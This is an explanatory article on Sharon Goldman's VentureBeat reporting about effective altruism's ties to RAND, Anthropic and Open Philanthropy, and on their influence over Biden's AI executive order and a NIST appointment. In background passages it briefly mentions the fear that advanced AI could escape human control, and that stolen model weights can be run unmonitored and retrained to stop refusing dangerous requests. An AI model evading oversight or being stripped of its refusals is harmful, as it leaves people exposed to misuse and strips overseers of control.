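# Sharon Goldman's VentureBeat reporting on effective altruism and AI security policy

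## Effective altruism, RAND and Politico's reporting in 2023

In December 2023 Sharon Goldman, who covered artificial intelligence for the technology news site VentureBeat, wrote that she had missed a web of links between the effective altruism movement and the people shaping US policy on AI security. Most of the links involved the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute that has advised the US government since the 1940s, and Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Goldman drew in part on the work of Brendan Bordelon, who covered tech lobbying for Politico and had spent the autumn reporting on the movement's funding in Washington.

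Bordelon's articles started an argument that is still going, and people on both sides tend to conflate three questions: whether a think tank took money from a donor, whether the money changed government policy, and whether such a change would be improper. The second question needs different evidence from the first. The third is separate because think tanks exist to advise governments, so their influence on policy is not necessarily improper.

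### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Matsakis (2023) recounted in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that it took shape in the 2010s around Oxford University and Silicon Valley. Its followers first concentrated on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare. A donor would compare how many lives a given sum could save in different programmes and fund the one that saved the most.

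Part of the movement later applied the same arithmetic to the distant future. Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation from existing, so on this reasoning even a small cut in its probability can outweigh a large, certain benefit to people living now. Followers call the danger of extinction, or of an equally permanent collapse, an existential risk. Many of them ranked advanced AI among the greatest of these risks because they feared that systems more capable than people might escape human control or help somebody build a biological weapon. The conclusion depends heavily on the probability assumed, and nobody has a dependable way to estimate it. Critics also say the focus draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs or credit.

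The movement's largest funder in this area was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. (It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.) Matsakis reported that it had spent more than $330 million by October 2023 on preventing harm from future AI models. That sum went to research and other work as well as policy. Open Philanthropy did not fund every group with EA roots that appeared in Washington that year. The founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Semafor, where Matsakis worked, that he was funding the group entirely himself.

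When a company finishes training an AI model, it has a very large file of numbers called the model weights. Training sets these numbers by running huge amounts of text through the network and adjusting each weight to make the next prediction slightly better. This can cost many millions of dollars, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model where the developer can't monitor it, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. People who worry about catastrophic misuse therefore treat stolen weights as a national security problem. They also tend to be wary of companies that publish their weights, since a company cannot recall them afterwards.

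### The October article

Bordelon's first long piece, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, appeared in Politico in mid-October 2023. Much of it concerned grants, the biggest of which went from Open Philanthropy to two institutions that Jason Matheny has led, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and RAND. Matheny used to run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In 2019 he founded CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. He worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and afterwards became RAND's chief executive.

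Most of Bordelon's figures can be set against what Open Philanthropy published about its own giving:

| Recipient | Politico | Open Philanthropy's records |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, launch, 2019 | $55 million | $55 million |
| CSET, further support, 2021 | $42 million | $8 million and $38.92 million |
| RAND, technology policy, April 2023 | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| RAND, biosecurity, 2023 | $10 million | $14 million |
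| RAND, technology policy, October 2023 | – | $10.5 million |

The $42 million matches the increase that CSET itself announced. As of May 2024, Open Philanthropy's record listed a larger sum for biosecurity, $14 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records the last gift in the table. That gift brings the year's total for RAND to about $30 million, roughly twice the sum of Politico's two figures, so Bordelon, if anything, understated the money.

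Matheny could spend all three RAND gifts at his discretion. He put the $5.5 million into a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Open Philanthropy, and part of the October money into a new centre for China studies and RAND's graduate school. A donor who attaches no tasks to a grant gives up the usual means of steering the work. Dewey Murdick, Matheny's successor at CSET, made that argument about CSET's funding, saying that experts set the agenda and researchers were free of short-term deliverables. But a gift that depends so much on one person also suggests that the donor already trusts his judgement about what matters.

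Open Philanthropy had been frank about the link. In explaining the launch grant, its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* credits Matheny with an interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible", which is close to a definition of effective altruism. The foundation added that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. The link is therefore about as well documented as such links can be, but that doesn't mean the donor was giving orders. Donors often back people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) concedes in an otherwise critical account.

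Bordelon also reported that Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner later described him as a major participant in the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Unlike a grant, the investment gave the chief donor a financial stake in a company that new AI rules would cover. In 2025 Moskovitz moved the stake, by then reportedly worth around $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

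### The Horizon fellows

The placement of staff in government drew the most attention in October. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with a technical background and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for a year or two. Open Philanthropy had started the programme and paid for it. In Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's findings that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen fellows and that the three senators whom the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on most for AI legislation (Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young) each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drawing up a plan to license AI developers. Others worked at the Departments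 of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and on the House and Senate committees that handle science and commerce.

Lazzaro called this influence covert, which overstates its secrecy. Open Philanthropy named the 2022 fellows on its own website, along with their host organisations and the cost of $2,869,940. Five of the 15 fellows listed went to government offices, including Heinrich's, and ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits. The arrangement was also legal. Lazzaro pointed to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows nonprofits to cover the salaries of people working in government.

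Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought the arrangement was bad even though it was legal. In his view, the AI industry was placing its own people in Congress, where they might write the rules for their field. "That is a conflict of interest," he said, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

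Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the foundation and Horizon were separate. He said Horizon's founders were consultants to Open Philanthropy when they began the fellowship, but only until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, gave a longer defence in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said Horizon took no policy positions, left each fellow's work to the fellow and the host office, and turned away donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He also said some people who came from AI companies were quite critical of their former employers because of what they had seen there.

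This answers Stretton fairly well on the idea that fellows carry out a funder's instructions, for which no one produced evidence, but less well on how fellows are selected. Zwetsloot had worked at CSET, which Open Philanthropy mainly funded, and had been a contractor at OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy committed $30 million in 2017. A programme that grows out of such a circle may well attract applicants who share its view of which problems are urgent, even if nobody screens for that view. Zwetsloot said Horizon would need to raise money from a wide range of donors, and it had a few others by then, but Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave it $11.8 million in 2023 alone. The fellows were not a partisan bloc, however. By the Washington Examiner's count in 2025, Horizon had placed nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows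 had also published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

### RAND and the executive order

Grants and job placements show ties, but the main evidence of influence on an actual policy came in mid-December, when Politico published Bordelon's *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*. The article concerned Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

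The article centered on Section 4 of the order, which required companies training the most powerful models to report to the government on their training plans, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Other parts of Section 4 covered foreign customers of US cloud computing and the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

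Bordelon relied on an unnamed AI researcher who knew how the order had been developed, and on a recording of an internal RAND meeting held days before the signing. On the recording, Matheny told staff that RAND's analyses had contributed to new export controls and to "a key executive action" due from the White House the following week. According to the researcher, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and some of his colleagues had given the White House substantial help with drafting the order, above all Section 4. In the researcher's opinion, RAND had gone beyond technical assistance and become an "influence operation" by acting as "the initial recommender for key provisions" instead of helping officials carry out their own priorities. Liberty Nation and other conservative outlets soon repeated the phrase "influence operation".

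In the recording, a RAND employee, prompted by the October article, also expressed concern to Matheny that the ties to effective altruism conflicted with the institute's reputation for rigorous and objective work. Matheny replied that policymakers were asking RAND about catastrophic risks from AI and that it would be irresponsible not to study them.

Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman, said RAND's role was to make initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions, and that RAND existed to share research and expertise with policymakers. He rejected the suggestion that Open Philanthropy had influenced the order through RAND, saying that funders have no influence on RAND's findings or recommendations.

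The recording and Hiday's statement show that RAND, by its own account, shaped some provisions. How much it shaped them is less certain, because the stronger claim rests on one anonymous person, and a chief executive speaking to his own staff has reason to play up their impact. Within a day or so, DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) enlarged the claim by describing RAND as "drafting the final documents", which goes well beyond making initial recommendations.

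Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, offered further evidence in a hostile letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. If he is right, the overlap is striking, but it also means that RAND had argued for these measures in public, under its own name, about six weeks before Biden signed the order. The overlap alone can't show which way the influence ran, because the White House may have gone to RAND for help with things it already wanted to do.

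This evidence also does not show that Open Philanthropy directed RAND's work on the order. The reporting requirements resembled what the foundation's network favoured, and the foundation had given RAND generous funding in the same year. Hiday's denial is what one would expect from a spokesman, but Bordelon produced no document or witness showing that a donor had asked for any provision. The order also had sections on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy, which made it much broader than Section 4 and hard to present as a victory for people who care only about extinction.

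At the end of December, Bordelon returned to the subject in *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*, which focused more on culture than money. It described a clash between newcomers from the EA and tech worlds, many of them young and convinced that catastrophe might be close, and established policy people who found their certainty off-putting. The article adds little evidence of influence, but it helps explain why many in Washington were ready to believe the worst about the network.

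### Who gains from licensing

The October article had also discussed who would benefit if the government adopted the policies the network wanted. Under the kind of licensing that Blumenthal proposed, a company would need the government's permission to develop the most advanced models. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only a few firms could meet such demands. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she said, in a passage that The New American reprinted. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, also thought that licensing would strengthen the leading companies. Levine replied that the rules would burden the largest firms.

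Both sides could be right. A rule can cost a big company more than a small one and still protect it, if the small one can't afford the lawyers and testing staff needed to comply. Much depends on the threshold at which the rule applies. The executive order required no licences, and its reporting duty began at a scale of computing that no publicly known model had reached in 2023, so an ordinary start-up had nothing to report. Levine has the better case on that measure. His argument is weaker for licensing, because every new competitor at the frontier would need a licence before it earned any revenue from its model. Strict requirements to protect weights would fall hardest on developers who give their weights away, which in 2023 included academic groups and small companies but also Meta, a large, established company.

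Critics in the October article also feared, in Politico's words, that talk of long-term risk would "divert Congress from more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". This fits awkwardly with Raji's account, in which the companies gain from regulation rather than from avoiding it. A company might hope for both a licence that keeps rivals out and no rules on bias or privacy, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

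Open Philanthropy's earlier views also don't fit well with the idea that it aimed from the start to protect its friends with a licensing regime. When it launched CSET in 2019, it listed among the grant's risks that heavy government involvement in AI, "and especially regulation", could be premature and harmful, and that the new centre might prompt such involvement by drawing attention to AI. A funder with that aim would have had little reason to publish this concern, though Open Philanthropy's view may have changed by 2023, as AI did.

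## Goldman's two articles of December 2023

On 15 December 2023 VentureBeat published Goldman's story on why AI companies guard their model weights. Her main source was Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, who said he spent almost half his time protecting one file, the terabyte or so of weights behind the Claude models. Clinton said Anthropic worried much more about proliferation than about protecting its intellectual property, which he knew some people saw as the reason. A criminal, a terrorist group or a foreign state that copied the file, he said, would have the entire network.

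Goldman also interviewed Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who had co-written a new interim RAND report on securing weights with three others. The report lists about 40 distinct ways to steal weights, including walking up to the machines, using stolen passwords and tampering with a supplier's products. Nevo directs RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats and emerging technologies. He was less worried about the models of 2023 than about their successors. He thought it plausible that AI models would matter to national security within two years, for example because somebody might use them to develop a biological weapon. He said companies were not on track to protect the weights from the attackers who would want them by then.

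Several people in the story disagreed. Goldman quoted a policy brief in which researchers at Stanford and Princeton wrote that there was only limited evidence that openly released weights add risk beyond that of closed models or older technology. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued that openness makes software safer because anyone can inspect it. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, thought it was too late to stop weights from spreading. Clinton himself agreed that the open models then available did not pose the risks that concerned him most. Goldman covered the dispute fairly, but she did not mention that her sources who worried about open weights had ties to effective altruism.

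By her account, Politico's article on RAND and the executive order appeared the next day. She read it, searched Google and the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and wrote in VentureBeat on 19 December that she had, at least in part, missed the story. She already knew that Anthropic had connections to the movement, including a $500 million stake held by FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, once effective altruism's most famous donor. She had not noticed how many connections there were in her own interviews, and she now listed seven.

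### A seat on Anthropic's trust

Matheny's link had the most formal power behind it. He was RAND's chief executive and also one of the five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and within four years it would choose a majority of them. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company expected them to stay out of daily business and concentrate on extreme events. It gave the example of making sure managers had reason to secure future models against nation-states instead of rushing them to market, which was close to the subject of Goldman's story. Matheny was a co-author of the interim report on how to secure models against such attackers.

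He therefore had a say in governing a company that the executive order would cover while leading an institute that, by its own account, had recommended parts of the order. That is a potential conflict of interest even if no money was involved. It doesn't show that he used one position to serve the other, and some evidence suggests he didn't speak for the company. In his October article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon reported that Matheny had recommended licences for advanced AI to the House Science Committee. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had tweeted in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

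Goldman wrote that Matheny's term would end on 31 December 2023. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's later explanation that he stepped down that month to preempt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. Trustees served one-year terms, so both accounts may be true. In October, RAND's spokesman had said only that a review had looked at the seat for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". Cruz's letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee released in September 2024, still described him as a member of the trust.

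Goldman left out a more direct link between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic that Bordelon had reported two months earlier. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors at the time. As a director, he voted on the company's decisions, whereas Matheny, as a trustee, helped choose the directors. Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser held no financial interest in the company.

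### Who paid for the research

Two of the seven links concerned money. Goldman reported that philanthropic gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy, had paid for both the Meselson Center and the report on weights. The funding statement in the final version of the report (RAND, 2024) credits "gifts from RAND supporters" and names no donors, although RAND commits in the same document to disclosing who funds its published research.

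Such gifts can decide which questions get studied. Without them, RAND might have had no team working on the theft of AI models in 2023, and officials might have heard less about it. The acknowledgments in the final version complicate the spokesman's denial that funders influence RAND's findings. RAND thanks Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, among others, for contributing to the report's "editing, reviewing, and strategic thinking." It does not say when he helped or what he suggested, and two other people served as peer reviewers. Still, help from a senior figure close to a donor is better evidence of involvement than the grant alone.

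Goldman's other funding link was the $100 million that Open Philanthropy had given CSET. Politico's figures add up to $97 million and the foundation's own records to almost $102 million, so her round number is fair. She did not mention that she had quoted a CSET researcher, Heather Frase, in the article of 15 December. Frase had said that people who download faulty open software mostly harm themselves, while openly released AI models may harm strangers, such as the targets of deepfake scams. Goldman's readers had therefore heard from people at three organisations with ties to Open Philanthropy or its main donor.

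### Authors, book clubs and careers

Goldman also wrote that the interim report's five authors were all strongly connected to the EA community. She had good evidence for Nevo, whose profile on a site for effective altruists said he was excited about "almost anything EA-related". He kept up the association afterwards, appearing in August 2024 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of the movement (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). For Matheny and Jeff Alstott, she could cite Politico, which had called them well-known effective altruists. She gave no details for Lahav or the fifth author, Ajay Karpur.

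Lahav also had a business interest, which Goldman did not mention. SecurityWeek later identified him as co-founder and chief executive of Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and the final version of RAND's report gives the same affiliation. Such a company gains if AI developers decide they need much better security. Some readers would want to know this at least as much as his views on philanthropy.

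The three remaining links were about the movement's interest in information security as a profession. Clinton had spoken in August 2023 at the Existential InfoSec Forum, which Goldman described as EA-funded. *Announcing the Existential InfoSec Forum* (calebp and van der Schoot, 2023) had promised a half-day of talks and workshops in Las Vegas for security people who wanted to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. Clinton also ran a book club with Wim van der Schoot, a colleague at Anthropic and one of the forum's organisers. And 80,000 Hours told its readers that securing the most advanced AI systems might be among the most valuable work they could do.

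The book club looks fairly mundane. Clinton advertised it in a post, *EA Infosec*, while he still led a security team at Google. He offered about 11 one-hour video meetings, starting on 1 April 2023, to discuss a manual on how Google secures its systems. On that timetable the first round would have ended around August, so Goldman's present tense ("runs") may have been out of date. Clinton also addressed effective altruists as "our community" in the post, which makes him a member by his own description.

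The book club and the careers page show how small the circle was, but they can't show influence on a policy. Van der Schoot prompted the book club, helped to announce the forum and commented on the *80,000 Hours career review* of information security. RAND's final version thanks both him and Clinton among the experts who contributed insights and ideas. But nobody at the club was writing rules, and the *80,000 Hours career review* makes the partly ordinary case that organisations can't do their work if attackers get at their confidential information.

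That acknowledgment matters more to Goldman's original story than most of what she listed. She had presented a company's security chief and a think tank's researchers as separate voices with the same concern. RAND gives no date for Clinton's help, but if he had already advised the researchers by the time of the interim report, he and the researchers were not fully independent, and their agreement counted for less than it seemed to.

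Goldman got some of the surrounding detail wrong. She called Karnofsky the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, but Politico had described him in October as its former chief executive and current director of AI strategy. (She was right that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.) She also wrote that all the non-employee directors of OpenAI, whose board had briefly fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November, had EA connections. Of the three, Helen Toner worked at CSET, and Cruz's letter calls Tasha McCauley, also an adjunct at RAND, an advocate of effective altruism. Adam D'Angelo's connection is much thinner. He sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company, which is a business tie to a donor and little evidence of what D'Angelo believes.

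### Nevo's reply

Goldman went back to Nevo, who told her that the connections should not surprise anyone. Until recently, he said, effective altruists had been one of the main groups discussing and working on AI safety and security, so anybody with a long record in the field had probably come across them. If most experienced people in a field have some contact with a movement, you learn little about a particular expert from finding such contact. Nevo's point also implies that an official who wanted advice on the subject in 2023 would have had trouble finding experienced people with no ties to the movement, which is much of what worried its critics.

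He also found Politico's article frustrating because he thought its conspiratorial tone implied that RAND was doing something inappropriate, when RAND had been giving policymakers research and analysis for decades. "It is literally what we do," he said. RAND's spokesman had offered the same defence, which doesn't address whether RAND should have said more about who was paying for the research.

Nevo said that neither he nor the Meselson Center had been directly involved in the order or even aware of it, and that their work had not affected its security rules. He probably meant that he had not known what would be in it, since he can hardly have been unaware that an order was coming. The White House had announced in July that it was developing one, in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and said so again in September, in *Biden-Harris Administration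 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Nevo did allow that the work of the center, which he described as RAND's youngest and one of its smallest, with a handful of researchers, might have indirectly influenced parts of the order that were not about security. Goldman did not report which parts he had in mind, but the most likely seems to be the screening of DNA synthesis, which he listed among the center's subjects. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required officials to write a framework for such screening within 180 days, and then required agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy from suppliers who follow it. This provision is in Section 4, which Politico's anonymous source said was the part RAND had done most to shape. If Nevo was thinking of this provision, his concession gives some support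 to the source's claim.

His last argument was about timing. He said the order's provisions on securing weights were already part of the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained months before the RAND report came out. The dates bear him out. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments on 21 July 2023, and Goldman was still calling the interim report new in mid-December. His account of the contents is only half right, as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) makes clear when set beside the order:

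| | Commitments, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, under the Defense Production Act |
| Duty concerning weights | Limit access to staff who need it, watch for insider threats, store the weights securely | Report who owns and holds the weights and what protects them |
| Reports to government on weights | None | Continuing |

In July the companies promised to protect their weights, but they did not have to tell the government how. The October order addressed the same concern by requiring them to report their protections, though it set no standard for them. People who asked who had shaped the order were asking about this new reporting duty. Even so, the July commitments show that effective altruists were not the only ones worried about stolen weights. Amazon and Microsoft had obvious commercial reasons to guard theirs. Meta could also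 sign, in the same month that it released the weights of its Llama 2 model, because the promise covered only unreleased weights.

The report was published too late to have inspired the order's provisions on model weights. Earlier drafts or conversations might have influenced them, but those are harder to date. The final version draws on interviews with 32 experts, six of them national security officials, and its acknowledgments include Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House. RAND does not say whether any of the interviews or Neuberger's contribution came before the order.

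Nevo was also speaking only for himself and his center, not for Matheny and Alstott, his co-authors on the interim report and the two people whom Politico connected with the order. Alstott was pressing related ideas in Washington well before July. In April 2023, according to Bordelon's October article, he emailed members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, a detailed plan for licensing AI in order to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said this was because the plan was not yet final. Nobody has shown that Alstott or Matheny had a part in the July commitments, but those commitments don't prove that RAND's people came late to the subject.

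### Should readers know what a source believes?

Goldman closed by asking why anyone should care what AI companies' security staff believe, when most organisations can't find enough security staff. The companies need somebody on the wall, she suggested, borrowing a phrase from the film *A Few Good Men*. She thought that she and others who wanted transparency from technology companies and policy leaders should care, because these issues would shape regulation and AI development for decades. A US policy expert had told her that people in policy circles tend not to think of AI as a field with ideological agendas, and that they are wrong. She did not name the expert, so readers could not examine that person's own beliefs.

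David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, had made a similar case to Politico about the Horizon fellows, calling for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared the arrangement to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that only looked independent.

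The objection is that this amounts to guilt by association. Goldman introduced effective altruism as what many call a "cult-like group" and immediately linked it to Bankman-Fried, whom a jury had convicted of fraud the month before. Nothing in her article connects Clinton or Nevo with his crimes. People who become convinced that AI is dangerous may also seek out effective altruists because they were among the few people working on the problem. In that case the opinion led to the affiliation, so the affiliation doesn't explain the opinion away. If beliefs are relevant, they are relevant for everyone, but Goldman told her readers where Patry and Falcon worked without asking whether they were committed to open software as a cause.

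The objection is a weak reason not to disclose money and positions. Reporters routinely mention that a source sits on a company's governing body or that an interested donor paid for a study, and Goldman's readers on 15 December would have benefited from knowing about Matheny's seat and the gifts to RAND. Whether to disclose a source's beliefs is harder to decide, because their relevance depends on what the source is claiming. An engineer can check whether attackers use stolen passwords without knowing anything about Nevo's philosophy. But few readers could check his forecast that AI models might matter to national security within two years, which was a personal judgement, so it helps to know that he belonged to a community in which many people already expected something similar.

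## Goldman's 2024 follow-ups: outside experts and the NIST appointment

Most of the people who warned about stolen weights in Goldman's December articles belonged to effective altruism or worked with people who did. In January 2024 she interviewed six people in business and policy for VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*. She wanted people who supported neither effective altruism nor its rival, effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose followers want to speed AI up. She asked whether other AI companies shared Anthropic's fears about weights, and whether people in Washington understood effective altruism's influence there.

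### Companies with ordinary reasons for secrecy

Two of the six had co-founded companies that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Nick Frosst of Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, said Cohere protects its weights because losing them would be a business risk. He did not think large language models posed an existential threat, and said true artificial general intelligence might arrive one day, but not soon. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs, in Tel Aviv, said his company treated its weights as trade secrets, and doubted that they were "the key enabler of bad actors".

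These rivals were protecting their model weights, as Anthropic was, but for the commercial reason that Clinton had played down in December. A company doesn't need to believe in existential risk to secure its weights. The companies disagree about whether the government should require it. A firm that fears for its trade secrets will spend up to roughly what they are worth to it on protecting them. The case for rules depends on a theft doing far more damage to other people than to the firm, which Frosst and Shoham doubted.

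Neither gave Goldman much argument for the doubt. Shoham said AI21 relied on strict terms of use, close work with its customers and models built for specific tasks, which are harder to abuse. Building models for specific tasks might help even after a theft, but terms of use would not stop someone who had stolen the file.

Frosst was harsher about the movement's philosophy. He said it hardly seemed to exist any more beyond AI. That was an exaggeration, since effective altruists were still raising large sums for malaria nets and other health programmes. He also objected to the idea that you can quantify the good you do, which he said leads people to make as much money as possible and spend all of it on the existential risk of AI. This description resembles Bankman-Fried, but it has no bearing on whether a thief could do serious harm with a stolen model.

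Goldman rightly told her readers that both companies were Anthropic's competitors. If customers and regulators accept Anthropic's account of the dangers, its rivals may face new costs and look careless by comparison. People outside the movement therefore weren't necessarily disinterested, though that doesn't make Frosst wrong, just as Anthropic's own interests don't make Clinton wrong. Mark Beall, another of the six, also had a commercial interest. His company, Gladstone AI, sells AI testing and training to government and industry, so it gains when its clients worry about AI. Beall stressed that Gladstone had taken no venture capital or philanthropic money.

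### Policy and security people

Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, had argued in Barron's in December that debates over philosophies such as effective altruism and e/acc were a distraction for AI policy. He told Goldman that neither philosophy was "particularly helpful", because both rested on a small group's assumptions about the world while there were real problems to deal with today. But he defended RAND, saying it thrived on diversity of thought. "I invite anyone to try to push an ideological agenda", he said, because RAND was not set up for that.

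It counts in RAND's favour that one of its researchers could say this in public. But Politico's story was about a few people around the chief executive, who could have influenced the executive order without persuading any sociologists to share their views.

Beall had been head of AI policy at the Defense Department and had helped set up its Joint AI Center. He thought the risks were clear and wanted safeguards, but he gave the movement no credit for them. He said defence officials had been working on AI long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that anyone who thought these officials were being duped was wrong. His account fits poorly with Nevo's statement in December that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups in the field. It is also evidence against the idea that officials had nobody else to ask. However,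 Beall was vouching for his former colleagues, and Goldman quoted nothing from him about who had drafted the order.

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, was the most sympathetic to the security case. His firm had just ranked "ungoverned AI" fourth among the top geopolitical risks of 2024. He called the debate over open and closed models legitimate and said it would be wrong to assume that the push to secure weights was "motivated purely by cynical business calculations". But he also wanted developers to test how ordinary use of their models affects social behaviour, and children in particular, and he had seen very little of that from effective altruists. This neglect follows directly from the movement's calculations about extinction. Once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, Bremmer said, "every other kind of risk pales into insignificance".

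Bremmer himself worried about election disinformation, and he predicted that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the US election that November. OpenAI didn't release it until August 2025, so outsiders' forecasts about AI deserved as much caution as Nevo's.

Dan deBeaubien, who led AI research at the SANS Institute, a large security training company, had heard of effective altruism and called it "a force that's out there", but he thought it was more like an ethical AI organisation. His concern was how people use chatbots at work. He is only one person, but his answer suggests that effective altruism hardly came up in ordinary cybersecurity and that Clinton's circle, with its forum and book club, was a small part of the profession.

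Goldman summed up her interviews as showing deep concern about the movement's growing influence on the security debate in Washington, along with acceptance by some that longer-term risks belong in that debate. The quotations support the acceptance better than the concern about influence. Frosst, Shoham, Posard and Bremmer criticised the movement's ideas or priorities, but none of the six named a policy that the movement had changed, and Beall denied that it was leading officials anywhere. The strongest words about influence, "an epic infiltration", came from an anonymous biosecurity researcher whom Politico had quoted. Goldman thought some of the Washington experts preferred coexisting with the movement to speaking out strongly on the record. That may be true, but readers have little way to check it.

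### The report of a revolt at NIST

Goldman's next big story concerned a job at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In November 2023 the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to help carry out the department's duties under the executive order. The institute had little money at first. In February 2024, Goldman reported in VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* that senators had requested $10 million to get it started, but the status of the request was unclear. Members of the House Science Committee had also complained to NIST about its lack of openness over research grants, including a possible one to RAND.

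In March, VentureBeat published *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*. The researcher was Paul Christiano, one of the best-known people in AI safety. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on making models act as people intend. He had also pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, where he launched a project to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. That project became a separate organisation, METR.

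Goldman wrote that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. She attributed this to at least two unnamed sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". One of them alleged that managers had rushed him through the hiring process and that nobody had known about it until that day. She also wrote that the appointment "was said to come directly from" the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, but did not identify who said this. By her account, employees were outraged because they feared that his association with effective altruism and with longtermism, which prioritizes humanity's long-term future, could compromise the institute's objectivity. Goldman asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment but printed no reply from any of them.

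The only person Goldman quoted by name was Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists. He said the executive order had given NIST specific tasks, including work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". In a post on X he added that fast hiring should be celebrated and that the order's deadlines required it. But he understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive, since they were used to methodical, well-grounded measurement and the new institute was to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it made star scientists quit.

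Kaushik's praise needs some qualification. Christiano's degrees are in mathematics and computer science, and his relevant experience was in testing what AI models can do. That background would help him design a test of whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon, but he would need chemists and biologists to judge the model's answers.

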